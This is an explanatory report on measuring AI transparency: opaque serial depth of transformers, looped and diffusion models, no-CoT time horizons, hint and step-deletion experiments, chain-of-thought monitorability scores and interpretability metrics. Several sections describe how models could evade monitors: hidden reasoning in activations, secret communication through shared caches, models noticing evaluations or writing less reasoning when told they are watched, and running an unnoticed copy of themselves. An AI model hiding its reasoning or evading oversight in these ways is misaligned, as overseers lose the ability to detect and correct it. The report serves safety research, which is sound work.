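Sheffield and colleagues also allow more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One gate can multiply two activations by their weights, add the results and turn a negative total into zero, which takes three steps in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' circuits. They replace the polynomial limit with a fixed maximum of 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

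depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17).

Most of each layer's depth comes from large sums. Four of them grow with the model's width, and one grows with the length of the text. The 17 covers smaller operations and is based on typical proportions for the attention heads and MLPs.

A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160, since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷. Doubling the length of the text adds 60 to the depth, doubling the width adds 240, and doubling the number of layers adds 5,160. If the model took 1,000 reasoning steps in activations, its depth would be about 5.2 million.

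These figures aren't comparable with those from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method. For Gemma 3 1B, a detailed calculation with the more powerful gates gives 1,954 instead of 4,490. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that a company that keeps its model's design secret report the model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

Depth has grown slowly among models with public designs. It rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used for each token, so a model needs 16 times as many to double its depth. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three to four years. They found no open-weight model that had both a readable chain of thought and a depth above 17,000.

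### Looped models

A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times before writing anything. If the 60-layer model ran all its layers four times, its depth would rise from 5,160 to about 20,600 without any new weights. This is a much smaller change than reasoning in activations for thousands of steps, but the fourfold increase would still equal six to eight years of growth at the rate Sheffield and colleagues expect.

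The issue became public in September 2026, when reports said OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used this design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the technique and take it much further.

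The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation just as adding ordinary layers does, and that making a model bigger has a similar effect. The depth measure supports this, since 60 layers used twice are about as deep as 120 used once. It also supports the experts' concern, because developers can add loops without adding weights. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, other things being equal, until interpretability methods can offer similar insight.

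### DiffusionGemma as a test case

Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much can depend on whether a model's intermediate steps count as readable. It is a text diffusion model, so it starts with a block of 256 random tokens, called a canvas, and revises them all together in up to 48 steps instead of writing one token at a time. When it finishes one canvas, it starts the next.

Between steps, DiffusionGemma passes on a readable token for each position in the canvas, along with a list of numbers that reflects all the tokens the model is considering there. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 70% and "Lyon" 30%, the list is 0.7 times the numbers that stand for "Paris" plus 0.3 times those for "Lyon". When the model is unsure about a position, that position gets a random token, so the list holds most of what the model has worked out about it.

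In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used the automatic program to calculate DiffusionGemma's depth under both assumptions. They compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model it is based on.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
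| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, so its typical depth would be about a third as large, which is still far more than Gemma 4's.

### Testing whether the states are readable

To find out which figure is more appropriate, Engels and colleagues limited what the model could pass from one step to the next. In one test, they kept the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the others. In another, they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 2%, and divides the remaining 3% among thousands of others. The second test keeps the first three tokens and removes any information in the exact probabilities of the rest.

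Neither restriction reduced DiffusionGemma's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so the information the model needs for these tasks fits into a few tokens per position. This is good evidence against a large hidden channel, at least on average. Engels and colleagues leave open whether the restrictions reduce performance on particular problems.

A short list of tokens could still be a code that people can't interpret. The researchers therefore ran the model on 800 prompts from real conversations and compared the tokens it was considering with the text it finally wrote. They counted a token as explained if it met any of these conditions:

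- it was the final token at the same position;
- it was a final token up to 10 positions away;
- it was similar in meaning to one of those tokens.

The researchers could explain more than 85% of the tokens with a probability above 0.03, even in the first steps. The model was mostly guessing what to write, or had chosen a word but not its exact place. Many of the top eight tokens were unexplained, especially in later steps. By then the model was often almost certain of one token, so the other seven may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that these tokens carried hidden reasoning.

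The categories are rather broad. A comma would often count as explained simply because another comma appears within 10 positions. A token can also resemble the final text and still do something that the final text doesn't show. In one case, the model had to continue a series of numbers in which each depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so someone who read only the finished text would never see a digit that was essential to the calculation.

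The order of the text can also mislead readers. When the model had to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before its reasoning, it first wrote 9. It then filled in the reasoning below and changed the answer to 8. An ordinary model can't revise earlier tokens.

Together, the tests support the lower figure for this model, but only for someone who reads the likely tokens at every step. Someone who sees only the finished canvas can't read anything between the first step and the last, so for them the higher figure applies. Engels and colleagues note that monitoring every step would be considerably more expensive. But they found that Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma were about equally easy to monitor from their written output, although most of the reasoning in those tests ran over several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order.

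Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth because the lists of numbers fail their rule. They accept that interpretability methods can often decode the lists but doubt that this will work as well for larger models. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result may not hold for other models. DiffusionGemma's design keeps the lists close to the numbers for real tokens, and a future model might lack this feature or lose it after heavy training on solving problems.

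### Why a high figure may mean little

An upper bound can show that a model is shallow but not that it is deep, since a better circuit might lower the bound. Comparing two models by their upper bounds is therefore risky. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised MLPs, are probably shallower than ordinary, dense ones. Their program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts test model that uses about 11 billion weights per token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. However, the test model had 28 layers and Gemma has 48, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

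The Gemma 4 results seem to contradict the suggestion. The mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B, has a bound of 21,235, while the larger dense model, Gemma 4 31B, has a bound of only 13,750. Engels and colleagues explain that, to save time, the 26B model's code sorts the tokens by expert, processes them in batches, and then puts them back in order. The program counts this sorting, but a better circuit would leave it out because it doesn't affect the result. DiffusionGemma has the same experts, so its figures have the same problem, and the ratio of 28.6 is less exact than it looks.

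A correct count can also be misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers twice in each of its 61 layers. This takes about 100 steps each time, or about 12,200 in total (100 × 2 × 61). Each rescaling uses only 16 numbers and no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a hidden plan. Without the rescaling, the longest remaining route would be 25% shorter. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might give less weight to routes that involve very little computation.

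### Routes that a figure can miss

A low figure is reassuring only if it covers every route that information can take. Transformers cache results from earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them. Normally, each layer reads only what the same layer stored, so information can't return to earlier layers through the cache. But some looped designs share one cache between loops, so the first loop on a new token can read what the last loop produced for the previous token.

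With four loops per token and 10,000 tokens, an opaque route could pass through up to 40,000 loops instead of four. The model would still write a token after every four loops, but its reasoning could continue through the cache whatever the tokens were. A limit of "at most four loops per token" is therefore not enough to establish a model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues count this design as substantially deeper because its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

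Groups of models raise a similar problem. If the models exchange ordinary text, the group's depth is the same as one model's. If they exchange activations, the group's depth depends on the longest chain of such messages. But depth doesn't measure how much the models exchange. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report depth with outside verification, and warns that sharing parts of a cache could let models communicate secretly while barely increasing depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

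### Room for hidden reasoning

Opaque serial depth measures how much hidden reasoning a design allows, though a model may do very little. Two models with the same design have the same depth, even if one is untrained and can't reason.

A model can also learn to do more hidden reasoning within the same depth. Researchers have trained models to do several steps of a chain of thought in a single pass, which leaves the depth unchanged because the circuit is the same. Engels and colleagues cite evidence that recent models are getting better at combining several facts without writing anything down.

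A limit on depth is most useful against misbehaviour that takes a long chain of reasoning, such as working out how to run a copy of the model without the company noticing. Sheffield and colleagues expect many of the most worrying actions to require this much reasoning, but acknowledge that a model can do some harmful things with little. Readable steps also help only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

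GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from depth alone. Its chain of thought is substantially less informative to monitors than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Sheffield and colleagues think its depth might be two or three times that of its predecessors, which could be part of the reason, but the cause is unclear. A more direct approach is to test what a model can do without writing any reasoning. However, the result depends on how much effort the testers put into bringing out the ability, and they can't run the test until the model has been trained.

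## Whether written reasoning accounts for the answer

Suppose a language model writes out its reasoning and then recommends refusing a loan. The written reasoning may have led to the recommendation, or the recommendation may have already been determined when the model processed the application, before it wrote any reasoning. Researchers who want to know how much the text explains have to separate three questions: whether the model needs to write its reasoning to reach its answer, whether the text matches what drove the answer, and whether a reader can infer the important facts from the text.

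Whether a model needed its written reasoning, whether the reasoning is accurate, and whether it reveals the real reason for the answer are separate questions. A model that can add 12 and 9 in a single pass doesn't need to write "12 + 9 = 21", but the line may still be accurate. Text that never mentions the real reason for a refusal can still reveal it, for example if it argues for approval until the last line.

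### Solving problems without writing anything

To test whether a model needs written reasoning, researchers make it answer immediately, often with a single token, so it must do all its reasoning in its activations. The usual score is the no-CoT (no chain of thought) time horizon, which is the time humans need for problems that the model solves half of the time.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated time horizons for easy maths problems solved without a written chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long the median participant in a US maths competition would need for each problem. No people were timed, so the horizons are only as accurate as the model's estimates.

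Researchers fit a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ),

where t is the human time for a problem, h is the horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. If h is 18.7 minutes and s is 0.554, the model solves 80% of problems that take people a minute and a half, and 20% of those that take a little under four hours.

Those values are one estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*. The test used 37 problem sets from *Think Fast* (2026), an earlier study of no-CoT horizons. Astra got at least 98% right on 10 of the sets, which left too few failures to fit the curve well. The 31 sets with short answers gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with a confidence interval that started at 13 minutes and had no useful upper limit. The testers then added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra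 would fail all of them. This reduced the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Their overall guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with an earlier estimate of 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

A commenter objected that nothing in the data shows Astra would fail every two-hour problem, and would conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. That seems fair, since the invented failures largely determine the upper end. The plain scores are firmer evidence of a large change:

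| Test without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The gains vary widely by task, which a single overall horizon doesn't show. Fitting each task separately gives Astra a horizon of about 24 minutes for competition maths and a minute and a half for sudoku.

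The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got a similar result with maths problems. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Astra could, without writing out its working, solve problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could do this with problems that would take those students more than about 6 minutes.

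A long horizon shows that a model can solve problems of that kind without writing out its reasoning, but when the model does write it out, the answer may still depend on what it wrote.

### Deleting steps from the reasoning

Effective Logical Depth (ELD) measures how much an answer depends on the text the model has in front of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, take a chain of thought that leads to the right answer, delete one step, and check whether the model still gets it right. They repeat this for every step and add up the damage:

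ELD = c × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₜ),

where ρ₁ is the share of cases in which deleting step 1 turns a right answer into a wrong one, t is the number of steps, and c is a scaling constant that can be set to 1. If deleting the four steps of a solution spoils the answer in 60%, 30%, 10% and 0% of cases, the ELD is 1.0. A solution padded out to twenty steps could have a lower ELD than this one, because deleting padding does no harm.

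In a related experiment, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B add up lists of whole numbers between −9 and 9. Without written reasoning, it got 34.4% of sums right for lists of four numbers and 1.2% for lists of 32. When it wrote a running total on each line, it got 100% and 57.6% right. They also gave the model the first few lines of its own correct working and told it to answer without writing any more. With 32 numbers and four lines of working, it got none of 288 sums right, so in this case its correct answers clearly depended on the written steps.

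A network can add numbers in pairs, so 32 numbers need only five rounds of addition, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues present the task as naturally taking one step per number. The failures therefore show what a small model from 2024 had learned to do in one pass, and a better-trained model of the same depth might not need the text.

ELD also depends on what the model may do after a deletion. The researchers removed early steps from human solutions to school maths problems. The model was still right nearly every time when it could read the answer off the remaining text, but its accuracy fell markedly when it had to solve the problem again from what was left. The same step can therefore count as unnecessary under one procedure and essential under the other, and the paper warns against treating the score as a breakdown of the model's "true reasoning".

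Deleting one step at a time can also miss the importance of steps that are duplicated. If two lines both state the subtotal, deleting either one may not change the answer, so they can both score 0 even though the answer depends on having one of them. The backup heads in GPT-2 small caused the same problem for tests of circuits.

### Planting a hint

A model can depend on its written reasoning and still leave out something that influenced the answer. Hint experiments test for this by adding an influence that the researchers know about:

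1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases admits that the hint played a part.

The score is the share of switched answers for which the text mentions using the hint. It needs a correction because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Suppose that, out of 100 questions with four options, the model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to the two other options 4 times in total. That is an average of 2 switches to each unhinted option, so about 2 of the 30 were probably chance and 28 were due to the hint. If 7 texts mention using the hint, the score is 7 out of 28, or 25%.

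Early tests found that models' written reasoning often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards particular answers, either by suggesting an answer in the prompt or by giving worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. Suggesting a wrong answer to GPT-3.5 caused the largest fall in accuracy, about 36 percentage points. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the nudge and instead argued for the wrong answer on other grounds. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the model used it, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%.

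But a model can follow a clue like "the professor says C" without any reasoning, so it may not need to write anything down. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR repeated the experiment with clues that required some reasoning. When a clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing, the text nearly always showed that the model was using it. Whether the text reveals a clue's influence therefore depends partly on whether the model needs to write in order to use the clue. As no-CoT horizons grow, models can use more clues without writing.

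Hint experiments also test only for influences that researchers planted. Written reasoning that includes the influence of a professor's remark could still omit an association between birthplace and risk that the model picked up in training. A researcher who doesn't suspect the association wouldn't know to plant a hint for it or look for it in the reasoning.

### What a reader can infer

A hint experiment counts only what the text admits, but an observer may be able to work out more than that. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), an OpenAI paper, therefore test whether a monitor, usually another language model, can infer particular facts from the reasoning. They use three types of test:

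- **Intervention tests** extend the hint experiments. The researchers change something in the input, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected what the model did.
- **Process tests** use problems whose valid routes to a solution are known. The monitor checks whether the reasoning shows the model taking one.
- **Outcome-property tests** concern the finished work. For example, the monitor has to say whether the model wrote code that passes the tests without doing the job.

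The score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor catches, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. The g-mean² score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because if only 5% of the work involves cheating, a monitor that labels everything honest is right 95% of the time. Its g-mean² is 0 because it catches no cheating. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is barely better than guessing.

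Suppose a hint in an intervention test raises the share of answers choosing B from 20% to 60%. About a third of the B answers would have been B anyway, and it is not an error for a monitor to find no trace of the hint in those cases. Nobody can tell which cases they are, so the analyst has to estimate the hint's effect by comparing answers with and without it. When the difference is small, the estimate is mostly noise. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan et al., 2026) released code for the score, along with a new filter that makes it less sensitive to such cases.

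Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone. Leading models at the time were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, earlier work by OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computation.

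The score depends on both the model and its monitor, so it may rise when a stronger monitor reads the same text, even though the model hasn't changed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead takes a human reader as its standard. It measures legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The paper treats the result as a lower bound, since an AI monitor might follow a text that a person could not. It also distinguishes both measures from faithfulness. A model that followed a professor's hint could write a clear, complete argument for option C and score well on both measures, even though the argument had nothing to do with its choice.

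Engels and colleagues used adapted versions of these tests and found DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 about equally easy to monitor. This shows that the two models' finished text is about equally useful for answering the monitor's questions. It doesn't settle whether people can read DiffusionGemma's intermediate states, because a model could produce equally useful text after a great deal of computation that nobody can read.

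### The trend in 2026

In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of why reasoning becomes harder to monitor. They looked at the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. They used two indirect measures: the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and CoT controllability, which is how often a model follows instructions about its own reasoning text, such as to avoid the word "chromosome" when reasoning about a genetics question. If a model can shape its reasoning on request, the text is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer.

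Models that were better at predicting text after pretraining were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Pretraining mainly aims to improve text prediction, so developers can't easily avoid also making models better at solving problems without written reasoning.

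Controllability has risen quickly. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Most of the other models tested were below 10%. Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later figures of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, all for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so the March figure isn't comparable with these three, which are comparable with each other.

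The March study also found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models less able to control their reasoning, by more than a factor of ten. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase that control. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, which would make it risky to predict a model's score from the type of training alone.

Neither indirect measure counts what a monitor misses. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but this result also comes from tests with explicit instructions. Models still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

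But more direct evidence also suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor. 凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than its predecessors, as OpenAI had found with GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) combines the institute's own tests with those of developers. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

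The tests may also become less reliable. In 96% of runs of one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. A score obtained under those conditions might not apply to ordinary use, where a model has less reason to think it is being tested.

### Readable steps and unexplained tokens

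A model could get excellent scores on all these tests and still be largely opaque, because the tests don't examine how the network produced each written step. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 408, so the total is 408 + 50 = 458". A monitor can tell that the model multiplied and then added, and can check both results. This is probably enough to tell whether the model did the sum or copied the answer from somewhere. But the text doesn't show how the network got 408. It might have multiplied digit by digit, combined a rough estimate with the correct last digit, or recalled the product from training.

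Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency from algorithmic transparency. Variable transparency means people understand snapshots of what the model has computed at certain points. Algorithmic transparency means they can use the snapshots to reconstruct how the model got from one to the next. A chain of thought provides a snapshot at every token and often suggests a process too, but the suggestion can be wrong. To check it, researchers would need something like an attribution graph for every token.

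Monitorability scores don't measure whether anyone can explain the model's internal computation, because the tests consist of particular questions with known answers. A monitor might correctly determine in every case whether a loan model relied on an applicant's debt, for a g-mean² of 1.0, without anyone being able to explain a single activation. That would satisfy a regulator who asked about debt, but an engineer who had to change how the model uses debt would know only where in the text to look and would still have to find out which weights to alter.

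An experiment with meaningless text shows that readable tokens can help a model compute an answer without revealing how. The testers who estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of each question, and still required an immediate answer. With 500 of these filler tokens, Astra's score on competition maths rose by 12.4 percentage points from 77.1%. The effect was much smaller on most other tests, and 10 filler tokens lowered the score on one of them by 14 points. In an ordinary transformer, extra tokens hardly lengthen the longest chain of computation, but they let the network do more computation in parallel.

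## Can the scores be combined into one number?

A researcher can make a summary score such as "this model is 70% explained" meaningful by specifying the process, the standard of explanation, the audience, the inputs and the baseline. For example, "this dictionary reproduces 70% of the variance in layer 20's activations on ordinary web text" is clear, and other people can check it. But it describes only one explanation of one part of the model, and the shorter phrase "70% explained" omits that limit.

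### Five dimensions

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues propose judging explanations of a model's inner workings on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is whether the importance a method assigns to a part matches the effect of changing that part. One measure is the correlation between the two over many inputs.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. Loss recovered and variance explained belong here.
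- Stability is whether the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
- Causal validity is whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour. If removing them costs 6 points on the target behaviour and 3 and 1 on two others, their specificity is 6 out of 10, or 60%.
- Human interpretability is whether the explanation helps people, for example to predict the model's outputs or fix its errors.

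The measures use different scales. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, the benefit to people is a difference between two success rates, and one of the stability measures has no upper limit, with lower values being better. Adding them up would require converting them to a common scale, and there is no standard way to do that.

Barez and colleagues argue that no single dimension is enough, because an explanation can be complete but impossible to follow, or easy to follow but wrong. They warn that researchers often present hand-picked examples and leave out failures, and that the field tends to reward explanations for being persuasive. They therefore recommend reporting all five dimensions, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines. They acknowledge that other formulas may be just as reasonable, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and that results depend on the task.

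### One model, three percentages

Even measures that all run from 0% to 100% can disagree. The figures in this table are illustrative:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 95% | 85% |
| Variance explained | 70% | 60% |
| Model's errors reproduced | 15% | 50% |

All three figures for model A could be correct, since an explanation can do well on average and still miss most of the model's mistakes. A simple average gives 60% for model A and 65% for model B. If loss counts for 60% of the total, variance for 30% and errors for 10%, the ranking reverses, with 79.5% for model A and 74% for model B. An engineer's purpose, rather than anything about the models, can be a good reason to choose particular weights, such as giving errors more weight when the goal is to fix mistakes.

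A single measure can also give very different results depending on how it is run. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested circuits that copy a token from earlier in a text. They ran each circuit with only the connections the search had selected, and again with every connection leaving the selected parts. The second version made the circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate. Both versions test "the circuit", so an index that included circuit accuracy would have to specify which one it used.

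### Averages hide rare inputs

Suppose an explanation covers 90% of a model's behaviour on every ordinary input, but one input in 100,000 triggers a behaviour that it doesn't explain at all. The average is then

0.99999 × 90% + 0.00001 × 0% = 89.9991%.

Anyone who rounds to one decimal place will report 90.0%, the same figure as if the trigger didn't exist. A random test would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including a trigger. Yet a service that handles 10 million requests a day would receive the trigger about 100 times in that day.

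Published circuits have the same problem on more ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the cases where three circuits differed most from the full model. For each circuit, it combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 sources of replacement activations and measured the KL divergence for all one million pairs.

| Task | Average | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Worst found |
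|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next item in Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years | 2.09 | 4.23 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

The worst cases for the indirect-object circuit often involved someone giving a "kiss" or a "necklace". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. This fits the later finding that restoring heads that carry information about the object lets the circuit reproduce more of the model's mistakes. The circuit for ranges of years was much more reliable, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

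The test itself may cause some of the failures. In seven of the ten worst cases for Python documentation, the replacement activations came from the same prompt, which pushed the circuit towards the word "file". Researchers therefore need to inspect a worst case before attributing it to a flaw in the explanation.

### Features that change with the random seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If SAEs found the model's true features, changing the seed should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired the most similar features. They counted a pair as shared if the features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, both in what activates them and in what they add to the reconstruction.

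Two SAEs for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of these had clear, accurate labels, so a single SAE probably misses features that people could understand.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one SAE reappeared in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the others, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and compared only what the features add to the reconstruction.

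Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. However, the unstable features from different SAEs covered roughly the same region of the activation space, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two people can describe places on the same map using different directions, one by how far north and east the places are, and the other by how far north-east and north-west.

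Stability can conflict with completeness. When Gerasimov and colleagues let the SAE use 80 features at a time instead of 32, the variance explained rose from 86.2% to 90.2%, but the share of stable features fell from 61.9% to 49.9%. To combine the two measures into one score, we would need to decide how much stability a percentage point of explained variance is worth. Gerasimov and colleagues could avoid this conflict by collecting features from several SAEs, keeping those that recurred most often, and then briefly training again.

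They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels could still score well, as in Heap and colleagues' tests, but few features were stable. Someone looking only at the label scores would have missed this problem, which is a good reason to report stability separately.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Different circuits can also explain the same behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that did the task perfectly, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each one as a set of logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five in similar networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced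 the number of explanations, so these toy networks may exaggerate the problem for language models.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small pretrained language models. In one example, the model has to work out "Simba" as a step towards the answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is "Simba", which made the model answer "Simba" to the original question. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on this and other two-step questions.

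The full group was rarely necessary. For *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. Sometimes two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preferred answer. Among the questions where the full group changed that answer, this was true of 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. A researcher who found only one of those subsets could easily mistake it for the only explanation.

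This matters more if the alternatives lead to different conclusions. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of settings from published work. A fixed rule turned the circuits into statements about which layers were most important and how many parts were involved. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to early layers, while the second most common attributed it to late layers.

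Using the same evaluation metric throughout only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only which layers were most important, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. This figure is a fairer estimate of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour happens, though it comes from one model and one task.

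Makou and colleagues found much less to worry about. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, varying how common the prompt tokens were and repeating each search three times. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections that most circuits shared preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

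The two studies can both be right, because Makou and colleagues used one search method on a copying task, whereas Mahale varied the method and its settings. Mahale's circuits also behaved differently from one another. Their successes and failures on the prompts matched barely more often than chance would predict, so the circuits were not just different descriptions of the same computation.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. But without one, the percentage of behaviour explained describes a particular explanation and shouldn't be treated as a property of the model. Two explanations that each cover 70% of a model's behaviour might together cover anything from 70% to 100%.

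### What a high score leaves open

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare the study of neural networks with neuroscience. They argue that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and that researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They then separate several questions that are easy to confuse:

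- Does the network use a piece of information, or is the information merely present?
- If changing a part affects the behaviour, what does that part do?
- How do the parts depend on each other?
- What stays the same under a different seed, task or model?

Each question needs its own evidence, so a good result on one can't make up for a missing answer to another. For example, silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the first result alone doesn't show that the region is essential for singing.

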